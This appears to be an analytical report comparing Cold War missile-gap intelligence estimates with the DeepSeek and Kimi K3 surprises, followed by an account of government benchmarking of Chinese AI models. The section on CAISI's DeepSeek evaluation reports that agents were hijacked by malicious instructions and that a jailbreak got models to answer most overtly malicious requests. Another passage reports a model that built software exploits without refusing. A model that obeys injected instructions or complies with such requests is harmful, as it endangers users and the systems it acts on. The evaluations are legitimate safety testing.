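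The agencies then began to push back their forecasts, as CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959) records. In May 1958 they moved the forecast date for the first missiles six months later because the Soviets had fired fewer test missiles than expected. In November they judged that reaching 500 missiles would probably take the full three years, which made 1962 the likely date.

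*Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, an estimate of August 1958 later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, used figures of 100 and 500 missiles to give some measure of what the Soviets could produce and deploy. According to a footnote, these figures were arbitrary and did not represent what the Soviets were likely to want or have. That distinction is hard to preserve when the figures are repeated without the footnote. Americans had talked of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour since Sputnik, and in 1959 the secretary of defense testified that the Soviets "could have" three times as many missiles as the United States in the near future.

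Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged such talk. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, reports that CIA analysts had accepted this as fact by June. Khrushchev was bluffing, but the analysts had some reason to believe him, because earlier Soviet announcements about missiles had generally reflected real tests. Page's colonel had made the opposite mistake in 1957, when he disbelieved what the Soviets said.

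### How the agencies came to disagree

In August 1959 a panel of outside experts gave the CIA a reason to doubt that the Soviets were running a crash missile programme. The panel had expected them to carry out 20 to 30 missile tests after its previous meeting, in November 1958, but they had carried out 15. It concluded that the Soviets were working at a deliberate pace.

The next major estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), accepted this but still forecast 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The agencies had no sightings to count, so they had to estimate the number indirectly. Parkinson and Potter explain that the low end of the range matched the output of one missile factory and the high end matched the output of two. The agencies also calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases and considered how many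 the Soviets would think worth having.

Most of the agencies thought the Soviets wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if they believed one was coming. Air Force intelligence thought they wanted decisive military superiority, and forecast 640 launchers by mid-1963, compared with 350 to 450 in the main estimate. The Air Force and the other agencies had seen the same few test firings, and their forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what the Soviets wanted.

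The argument became public in January 1960. The new secretary of defense told Congress that the missile gap had disappeared because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson summoned Dulles to explain why the method had changed. Dulles insisted that the agency only had more evidence, and he was angry enough afterward to order a new search for Soviet missile sites.

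Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, told Dulles that nobody had identified an operational launch site. The CIA had the equivalent of 10 to 12 full-time analysts on the question, too few to work systematically through all the material the intelligence agencies already held. Even so, Inlow thought that doubling or tripling their number would probably not speed progress much in the next year or two. An interagency group then examined about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and rated four others as possible.

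The group first had to obtain the Air Force's list of suspected sites, which the Air Force had not shared. The chairman of the parent committee, an Air Force colonel, reported that demanding the list had been like serving a summons on his own service.

The CIA's analysts could explain the missing launch sites, because American spy planes had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union. Using information from American missile contractors, Inlow calculated that building a force of 500 missiles on the expected schedule would also take many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers. The analysts had more trouble explaining why there was no sign of an effort on that scale. The Air Force replied that collectors were missing the evidence.

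By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on even a range. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* set out three possible Soviet programmes, recorded which agency believed in which, and carried 36 dissenting footnotes. In one of them the Army made what now looks like the best argument in the document, that much of the direct evidence was evidence of absence and that setting it aside as insufficient led to overestimates.

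The table compares the main forecasts with the actual number of Soviet launchers, which Parkinson and Potter take from later analysis. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Whose forecast | ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | ICBM launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
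| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Majority | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | At least 120 | 550 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "A few" | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | Majority | 10–25 (as of September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |
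| **Actual number** | | **4** | **91** |

Budget interests probably influenced these numbers. A large Soviet missile force was an argument for more American bombers and missiles, many of which the Air Force would operate. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA booklet by Bird and Bird, concludes that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they also had an interest, in their case in low figures.

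But an agency's interests don't reliably show whether it is right. The Army and Navy had as much at stake as the Air Force and made the most accurate estimates. The CIA was not buying missiles, yet its August 1960 forecast for mid-1963 was more than four times too high. The histories that blame the Air Force are also the CIA's, and the CIA gained a larger role in military analysis from the affair.

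### From argument to counting

The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, had photographed Tyuratam in August 1957, but each flight could cover only a small part of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several suspected missile sites, including Plesetsk and Yur'ya in northern Russia. Parkinson and Potter believe it would have found launch facilities at both. The United States sent no more U-2s over the country.

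Three months later Corona, a secret programme of photographic satellites, succeeded on its fourteenth attempt. The satellite dropped its film back to earth, and that one mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The pictures were less sharp, but wide coverage mattered more than detail for the missile question, because analysts could show that the Soviets had few missiles only by searching nearly everywhere missiles might be.

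The agencies knew what to look for because deployed launch sites closely resembled those at the test range. By September 1961 they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) listed five confirmed or possible missile complexes, two of them in places that nobody had suspected. Many of the suspected sites were empty. The agencies made a "sharp downward revision" in their estimate, to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers, which was probably still too high. Their estimate of medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe, hardly changed.

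Counting also improved the forecast. For the high end of their mid-1963 range, the agencies assumed that the Soviets had eight complexes under construction, each with eight launchers, and would start four more by the end of the year. These 96 launchers, added to about 25 existing ones, made a total of 121. For the low end, they assumed eight new complexes in all and ten existing launchers, for a total of 74. The true number was 91. The method worked because a complex took about a year and a half or more to build, so nearly every launcher that would be ready in mid-1963 had to be under construction by the end of 1961.

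Photographs did not show why the Soviets had so few missiles. Part of the answer came from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British. In the spring of 1961 he told them that Khrushchev had hardly any of the missiles he claimed. Other evidence pointed to a smaller missile that the Soviets had begun testing. The first Soviet ICBM flew well but was impractical as a weapon, because it could not be kept fuelled for long and needed enormous support facilities. The agencies now concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for the smaller missile. American analysts had seen tests of the first missile continue and assumed that deployment would follow.

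Satellites were much less useful for forecasting Soviet forces years ahead, because images of construction sites in 1961 could not show decisions that Soviet leaders had yet to make. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* (1996) faults the forecasts of the 1960s for failing to recognise how much those leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force.

### Which parts of AI could be counted

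Missile sites were large, few, fixed and slow to build. The biggest AI data centres largely share these properties. They need big buildings, cooling equipment and high-capacity power connections, they cannot move, and their cost limits how many a country can have. Analysts can therefore hope to find them from above and watch them being built.

Analysts would still learn less from counting data centres than they did from counting launchers. A launcher has one use, but a data centre can train a new model, run an old one for customers or do work unrelated to AI, and may look much the same from outside in each case. A data centre is also an input to AI, as uranium was to the Soviet bomb, and a laboratory may get more or less out of it than an outsider expects.

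AI models have none of the four properties. A model is a set of files that its owner can copy, send abroad or run in several places at once, and can improve without constructing a building. Analysts who see no new construction for a year therefore cannot infer that the models have stayed the same, whereas analysts in 1961 could make roughly that inference about missiles.

### The response to Sputnik

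The best-known institutional response was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which the US government founded in 1958 to fund advanced military research. Bird and Bird also credit the Soviet successes of 1957 with prompting new science and engineering courses, financial aid for students, and new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Eisenhower approved Corona in February 1958.

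The CIA also made changes. Consultants told Dulles that the agency needed more technical expertise and direct links with American missile contractors. Inlow later used this kind of source to work out how visible a large Soviet programme should be. Ryan and Keeley also list a task force on guided missiles among the responses to Sputnik. But Parkinson and Potter date the task force to 1960, after the Senate questioned Dulles, which would make it a response to the missile gap rather than to Sputnik.

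Intelligence on the satellite seems to have been mostly sound, even though these reforms might suggest that it failed. The agencies gave the president the right year for the launch and a fair account of what was at stake, though they could have done better on the month. ARPA addressed a fear that the United States was falling behind in research, and better warning of Sputnik would not have removed that fear. If the government had published its estimates, the launch might have been less of a shock and the reforms might have had less support.

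The missile gap was a real failure of both intelligence collection and analysis. The response to it was less clearly useful. It brought the CIA's missile analysts together in one team, but it also helped justify spending against a Soviet force that did not exist. The United States deployed its first ICBMs in 1959, and according to Bird and Bird it was ahead by 1961 and probably from the start.

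## The DeepSeek surprise of January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer. A week later American technology shares fell sharply. Nvidia, whose chips train most leading AI models, lost nearly 17 per cent of its value, according to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site. The White House said that DeepSeek was a wake-up call for American industry and that the National Security Council was reviewing it.

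The Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival* reported that some people in Washington spoke of a "Sputnik moment" for AI. The comparison fits better than they may have intended, because the Soviets had announced their satellite beforehand and DeepSeek had publicly discussed its aims, chips and methods for almost two years.

### What a reader could have known

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by computer. High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would build large AI models, and in May it named the new company. In an interview published that month by the Chinese business outlet Waves, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), the founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that DeepSeek would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, and would leave applications to others.

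The article also reported that in 2021 High-Flyer had invested 1 billion yuan, roughly $140 million, in a computer with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. These are graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that do most AI training. Yu cited a Chinese business publication's finding that at most five companies in China had more than 10,000 GPUs. A reader in May 2023 could therefore have known that DeepSeek had money, chips and ambition, but not whether it could build a good model.

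The first strong evidence of DeepSeek's skill came in May 2024 with DeepSeek-V2. The company charged about one yuan to process a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The price was low partly because DeepSeek had redesigned the part of the model that keeps track of earlier text, cutting that part's memory use to between 5 and 13 per cent of the usual amount. Larger Chinese companies soon cut their prices too.

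Readers of English-language coverage could easily have missed DeepSeek's part in the price war. On 22 May, TechNode (2024) named ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu in its report, but not DeepSeek. Chinese coverage was better, and *Igniting a price war in the Chinese large-scale model market* (Zhao, 2024) credited DeepSeek's V2 with starting the price war.

Waves interviewed Liang again in July 2024. The American newsletter ChinaTalk published an annotated translation, *Deepseek*, which quotes foreign praise for V2. The chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American laboratory Anthropic, expected Chinese models to become as formidable as Chinese drones and electric cars.

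But Liang also gave reasons to doubt that China would catch up soon. He estimated that the best Chinese work needed about four times the computing power of the best foreign work to get the same result, and said DeepSeek was trying to close the gap. He said the company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, and that it had never had a problem with money.

In August 2024 DeepSeek published the design of its 10,000-chip computer, and by the end of the year it had released a preview of R1. In the introduction to its translation, ChinaTalk reported that the model had beaten o1 on several reasoning tests and called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". It also repeated a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips. ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024), a technology blog post, discussed the translation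 on 31 December, before the panic.

DeepSeek released its next general model, V3, in late December (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, 2025). The accompanying paper reported that V3 performed on par with leading American models and cost about $5.6 million to train. It also reported that DeepSeek had used an R1 model to improve V3's reasoning. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the $5.6 million "a joke of a budget" (Fortune, 2026).

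The figure that alarmed investors had been public for about a month when shares fell on 27 January. The main changes since then were that R1 was out and DeepSeek's free app had become one of the most downloaded in the United States. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes another public clue, Chinese state broadcaster footage of Liang among officials and the heads of state-owned companies at a policy symposium.

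### What the $5.6 million covered

The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek multiplied the GPU hours used in the final training of V3 by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It published a separate figure for R1 in a later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| Stage of training | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: learning from 14.8 trillion tokens of data | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
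| V3: learning to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1: additional training on top of V3's base model | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Immediately after giving the V3 total, the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that the figure excludes earlier research and the trial runs used to choose methods and data. The total also excludes salaries. Because DeepSeek assumed a rental price, the figure does not show what the company or its parent paid for chips. High-Flyer's 2021 computer alone cost about 25 times the V3 total, though DeepSeek trained V3 on a separate set of 2,048 chips. The R1 figure similarly excludes DeepSeek's initial tests of its method on a smaller model, which used A100 chips.

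The $5.6 million is therefore an estimate of the cost of repeating V3's final training for someone who already had the method, the data and the staff. Many people took it as the cost of building a laboratory that could compete with OpenAI. DeepSeek never gave that larger figure, which would matter much more to an official deciding on chip exports.

DeepSeek still used much less computing power to train V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, an American model from Meta that performed about as well or worse. Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips, about 11 times as many hours as DeepSeek used for V3. Comparing these figures is fairer than comparing DeepSeek's final training with an American company's whole budget. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* repeated a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models.

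Analysts can also check whether the reported GPU hours are plausible. Training takes roughly six computing operations per token of data for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) in use. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, a design called mixture-of-experts. Multiplying 6 by 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar 2.9 × 10²⁴ with its own formulas and converts this to about 2.5 million GPU hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

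This makes it unlikely that DeepSeek invented the number, but it isn't proof. Anyone can confirm V3's size, because DeepSeek published the model's parameters, but outsiders have to take DeepSeek's word for the amount of training data.

### Did the agencies neglect commercial technology?

*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, blames the intelligence agencies' priorities. It argues that most of their collectors and analysts still work on traditional security threats, and that foreign technology without a direct military use gets too little attention. It proposes a stronger office for economic and technological intelligence and lists signs that analysts could have noticed, though some of these are much better than others.

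The essay is right about the Chinese press profiles. The May 2023 interview was public, detailed and largely accurate about what DeepSeek would do. The essay also counts DeepSeek's stated pursuit of AGI as a sign. That would not have meant much by itself, because a company can announce that aim without any way to reach it. It meant more alongside 10,000 GPUs, which the essay oddly does not mention. The chips were probably the best early reason to take DeepSeek seriously.

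The office did little to distinguish DeepSeek from other technology companies. According to the essay, DeepSeek was building a "massive" office of 1,950 square metres in Zhongguancun, a technology district in Beijing. At ten square metres a person, that would hold about 195 people, which is not unusual for a technology company. Many other companies also had offices in the district, so an analyst who filtered by location would have had a very long list. The essay later says that DeepSeek has its headquarters in Hangzhou, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and doesn't explain the difference. The two statements can both be true, since DeepSeek's August 2024 paper gives a Beijing address.

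Hangzhou's subsidies have the same problem. The city offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year in vouchers towards computing costs. The essay says this should have drawn analysts' attention to local companies, but gives no evidence that DeepSeek received any vouchers. DeepSeek's rich parent company had its own computers, so DeepSeek needed the vouchers less than most developers did. Alibaba is also based in Hangzhou, and an analyst tracking the subsidies would probably have looked at it first.

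The essay also mentions reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot since the autumn of 2024. In a letter to the Pentagon's chief information officer, a US senator cited a Bloomberg article about this use and raised it as a cybersecurity concern (Budd, 2025). This use does not show that anyone was assessing DeepSeek as a company.

SemiAnalysis's reports are the strongest item on the list because they came from specialists, dealt with DeepSeek's work and appeared before the surprise. An agency that subscribed to a few such publications and had someone read the V2 paper would have learned more than by tracking office leases.

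The timeline supports the essay's point that following DeepSeek did not require spies. A small team that read Chinese and understood AI research could have had a good file on the company by the summer of 2024. But the timeline does not show that the agencies lacked such a team. Senior officials in two administrations said they were surprised, and the essay infers from this that the agencies gave no real warning. However, Betts found in his study of surprise attacks that leaders often disbelieve the warnings they get, so the officials' surprise is weak evidence about what the agencies told them.

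### Did officials fail to ask the researchers?

Langan Riekhof and Lin put less weight on collection. They write that R1 shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers, who had a more accurate picture of Chinese progress, and that officials did not talk to researchers often enough. They also see a failure of imagination. China watchers assumed that American export controls, which restricted China's access to the best chips, would hold its laboratories back, and did not consider that Chinese engineers might write software that got more out of weaker chips.

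As evidence that researchers were calm, Langan Riekhof and Lin cite comments by Stanford faculty dated 13 February 2025, more than three weeks after R1 came out. By then it was easy to say that the model had been no great shock. Clark and Patel's remarks are better evidence because they date from 2024, before the release.

An account from OpenAI complicates the claim that officials and researchers did not talk. Katrina Mulligan, who worked on the company's ties with military and intelligence officials, said at a June 2025 conference that her team had spoken to senior officials before OpenAI released its first reasoning model (The Washington Times, 2025). They included some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy. OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, and DeepSeek caught up five months later.

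The forecast was very good on timing. But OpenAI had expected another American laboratory to catch up first, and Mulligan called DeepSeek's arrival "jarring" for the company, its competitors and the government. So at least some officials had consulted leading researchers, but those researchers had underestimated China too. Mulligan had some reason to present OpenAI as a useful source for the government, though admitting that the company was wrong about its main foreign rival does not flatter it.

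"Talk to researchers" is therefore too general a lesson, because an official who wanted a full answer needed to ask two groups. OpenAI knew how hard its own method would be to copy, and people who had read DeepSeek's papers closely knew more about who might copy it.

The argument about software is stronger. An, Bi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* how DeepSeek built its 10,000-chip computer from a cheaper version of the A100. Each server delivered about 83 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's standard machine at 60 per cent of the price, and DeepSeek wrote its own software to move data between chips efficiently. The V3 report describes similar work on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed with slower connections to comply with American export rules. The software let the chips keep calculating while they exchanged data, which reduced the delay caused by the slower connections.

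The engineers began to economise before the export controls that Langan Riekhof and Lin present as the reason for this approach. DeepSeek's parent built the first computer in 2021, and the United States did not restrict exports of the A100 until October 2022. The engineers had learned to economise to save money, and the skill became more valuable when the controls arrived. Analysts watching how Chinese laboratories reacted to the controls would have missed the start of this, but they could have found it in the laboratories' engineering papers, at least from August 2024.

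### Was the reaction the mistake?

Another possibility is that R1 was roughly what existing trends predicted, and that investors and officials misread it. The calculations of V3's training cost support this view. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* concludes that DeepSeek's design still followed the known relationships between model size, data and training cost. OpenAI's forecast of a four-to-six-month lead is also consistent with this view.

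In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 had mixed results against OpenAI's o1. R1 scored slightly higher than o1 on a programming test (65.9 per cent against 63.4), slightly lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.7) and much lower on short factual questions (30.1 against 47). DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble getting access to the model from China. The US government ran its own tests of DeepSeek models later.

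*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* makes clear that the cost formulas predict how much computing a training run needs, not how capable the resulting model will be. V3's cost can therefore be normal for a model of its design even if its performance for that cost is unusually good, as the comparison with Llama suggests. An official could also have inferred from the general trend towards cheaper models that someone would soon match o1 at a lower cost, but not that a Chinese company would do it first.

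The market reaction to R1 looks mostly wrong. Many investors feared that companies would need far fewer chips, but share prices recovered and technology companies kept spending on data centres. The misread cost figure probably contributed to the reaction. Policymakers, however, were right to reconsider their assumptions. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, they had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale, and R1 was good evidence against that whether or not it fitted a trend.

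After the sell-off, ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: what it means and what happens next* advised most people to pause before seeing a larger pattern in one unusual company. That was sensible given the evidence then, but a pattern did follow. Fortune later judged that DeepSeek's decision to let anyone download its models mattered more than the sell-off, because it helped inspire several other Chinese laboratories to do the same.

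### What the secret record could change

As the Cipher Brief essay concedes, public sources cannot settle any of these explanations, because the agencies' reporting on DeepSeek is classified. An agency may have known about High-Flyer's chips in 2023, written a good paper on V2 in 2024 and sent it to officials who did not read it. Or perhaps no agency studied DeepSeek until its app topped the download charts. Officials would have been equally surprised in both cases, but the first would call for better warning and the second for better collection and analysis.

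Public statements offer only hints about the intelligence agencies' assessment of R1. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) reports that nine days after the model's release, Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still asking whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed. He said someone had suggested to him that China might be lying. Warner had access to classified briefings, so his comments may mean that the agencies had not given the committee a confident answer. He might also have been avoiding disclosing to reporters what the agencies had said. In any case, researchers could already download R1 and test it themselves.

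Later testimony may not help much without the documents, as Hillenkoetter's defence of the CIA's Soviet bomb estimate showed. For DeepSeek, those would be reports written before January 2025 and a record of who received them.

### Kimi K3 and the second surprise

Eighteen months later, another Chinese model tested what investors and officials had learned. Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it led a ranking of models for front-end coding, which means programming what users see on a website, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). It also came third on a broad index of model ability.

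Moonshot's K3 came after plenty of warning. The company had attracted attention with an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K2, in July 2025. DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in April 2026, and Z.ai, another Chinese company, released a strong model in June. The US government had said earlier in the year that it was about eight months ahead of China, according to AFP's *China's Moonshot AI chases 'DeepSeek moment' with much-hyped model* (2026). Anyone who believed that estimate should have expected Chinese models to keep following closely behind American ones. Moonshot said K3 still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

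Even so, the Associated Press reported that K3 had surprised the American technology industry, in a story KIRO 7 ran as *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*. The analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an overreaction "shockingly similar" to the one in 2025.

Investors were calmer than in 2025. On 17 July the Nasdaq closed down 1.4 per cent and Nvidia fell a little over 2 per cent, according to CNN Newsource's *Stocks Fall as China AI Breakthrough Raises Concerns Over Tech Market* (2026). Asian markets fell further, with Taiwan losing more than 6 per cent and Japan 4 per cent, according to Towfighi and Isidore's *Nasdaq sinks 2%, Asian stocks drop on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). K3 does not explain all of these losses, because chip shares had been sliding since late June, oil prices were rising, and Google had reportedly delayed a major model.

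The fall may have been smaller because investors had learned from 2025, when the panic passed quickly. But K3 also challenged their assumptions about cost less. It was more expensive to use than any previous Chinese model, though still half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and there was no equivalent of the $5.6 million figure.

The best-known response in Washington came from David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. He called the release "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," according to ANI's *China's Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3, Closing AI Gap with US Rivals* (2026). Sacks blamed obstacles to new data centres, state regulations and proposals to make companies get approval before releasing advanced models. A coding ranking one day after the launch could not show that these had helped Moonshot, though they may be real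 handicaps. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reported that K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the broad index by September as newer models came out.

The episode does not show whether the intelligence agencies had improved, since any warning they gave about Moonshot would also be secret. Outside analysts could download K3 from 26 July, ten days after its launch, but they were in some ways worse placed than they had been with DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published the type and number of chips used to train V3 and the hours they ran, while Moonshot did not say at launch what hardware it had used. American AI companies had also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of training their models on the outputs of American ones. If that was true, K3's abilities were a less reliable guide to what Moonshot could do alone.

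## Testing released Chinese models

When a company releases an open-weight model, a foreign government can download it and test it directly, without needing spies or inferences from chips and buildings. This works well for assessing Chinese models because nearly all of the leading ones are open-weight, while the leading American ones are not, as the research group Epoch AI points out.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests released Chinese models publicly. It is an office in the Department of Commerce, not an intelligence agency. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results.

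### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how staff downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran it on cloud servers that CAISI controlled. They used Z.ai's recommended settings, then checked their set-up by reproducing the scores Z.ai had published for two tests.

CAISI then ran a series of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way to score the results. Some tasks are exam questions. Others, such as repairing software, take many steps, so CAISI ran each model inside a simple program that let it use tools. CAISI also limited how much text the model could read and write during these tasks.

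Because the model ran on CAISI's servers, Z.ai could not see the questions, substitute a better model or cut off access. But customers who use Z.ai's own service may get different results, especially on security, where a company can add filters around the model.

### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (the original R1, its May 2025 update, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

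The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark, but the gap varied by subject. In scores that CAISI published that December, V3.1 solved 40 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 scored 89 per cent and GPT-5 scored 89.8 per cent. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the evaluation showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind", which was a fair description of the hacking results but wrong about general knowledge.

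DeepSeek's reputation for low prices also suffered. CAISI found that one American model cost 35 per cent less to use, on average, than V3.1 for similar performance. That figure covers running the models and excludes the training cost that had alarmed investors in January.

The security results were worse. CAISI tested the models as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as email, and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow these instructions. With a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, it answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. These findings matter to anyone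 deciding whether to use DeepSeek, but they are little help in judging how advanced its engineers are.

### Later evaluations

In December 2025 CAISI reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which had come out on 6 November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Both models scored 40 per cent on Cybench, but on another hacking test Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 per cent and V3.1 scored 36.7. In the censorship test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

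DeepSeek's V4 Pro followed in the spring. CAISI (2026) concluded on 1 May that it was the best Chinese model yet and about eight months behind the American frontier. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, except for the overall score in the last row.

| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
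| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | No score | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
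| **Overall** | | **1260** | **999** | **749** | **800** |

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The cost finding had reversed since September. V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI compared.

In July CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. It performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as well at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Publicly known attacks never hijacked it, so not all Chinese models have the weakness that CAISI had found in DeepSeek's agents. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it refused none.

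The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs similar tests, mainly of hacking. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched American models from four months earlier and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking. The institute's headline figure of four to seven months therefore understates how far V4 Pro lagged in the simulated attack.

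The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published their findings on 23 July, before Moonshot had released the weights. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way K3 was hosted limited them to a few hacking tests. One was ExploitBench, which asks a model to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. But K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

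K3 had looked much stronger a week earlier. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Both results can be right, because people may like K3's answers as much as Sol's even if K3 is much worse at breaking into computers. An official worried about cyberattacks should care more about how well K3 can break into computers than about its Arena ranking.

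### How a score becomes a number of months

To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

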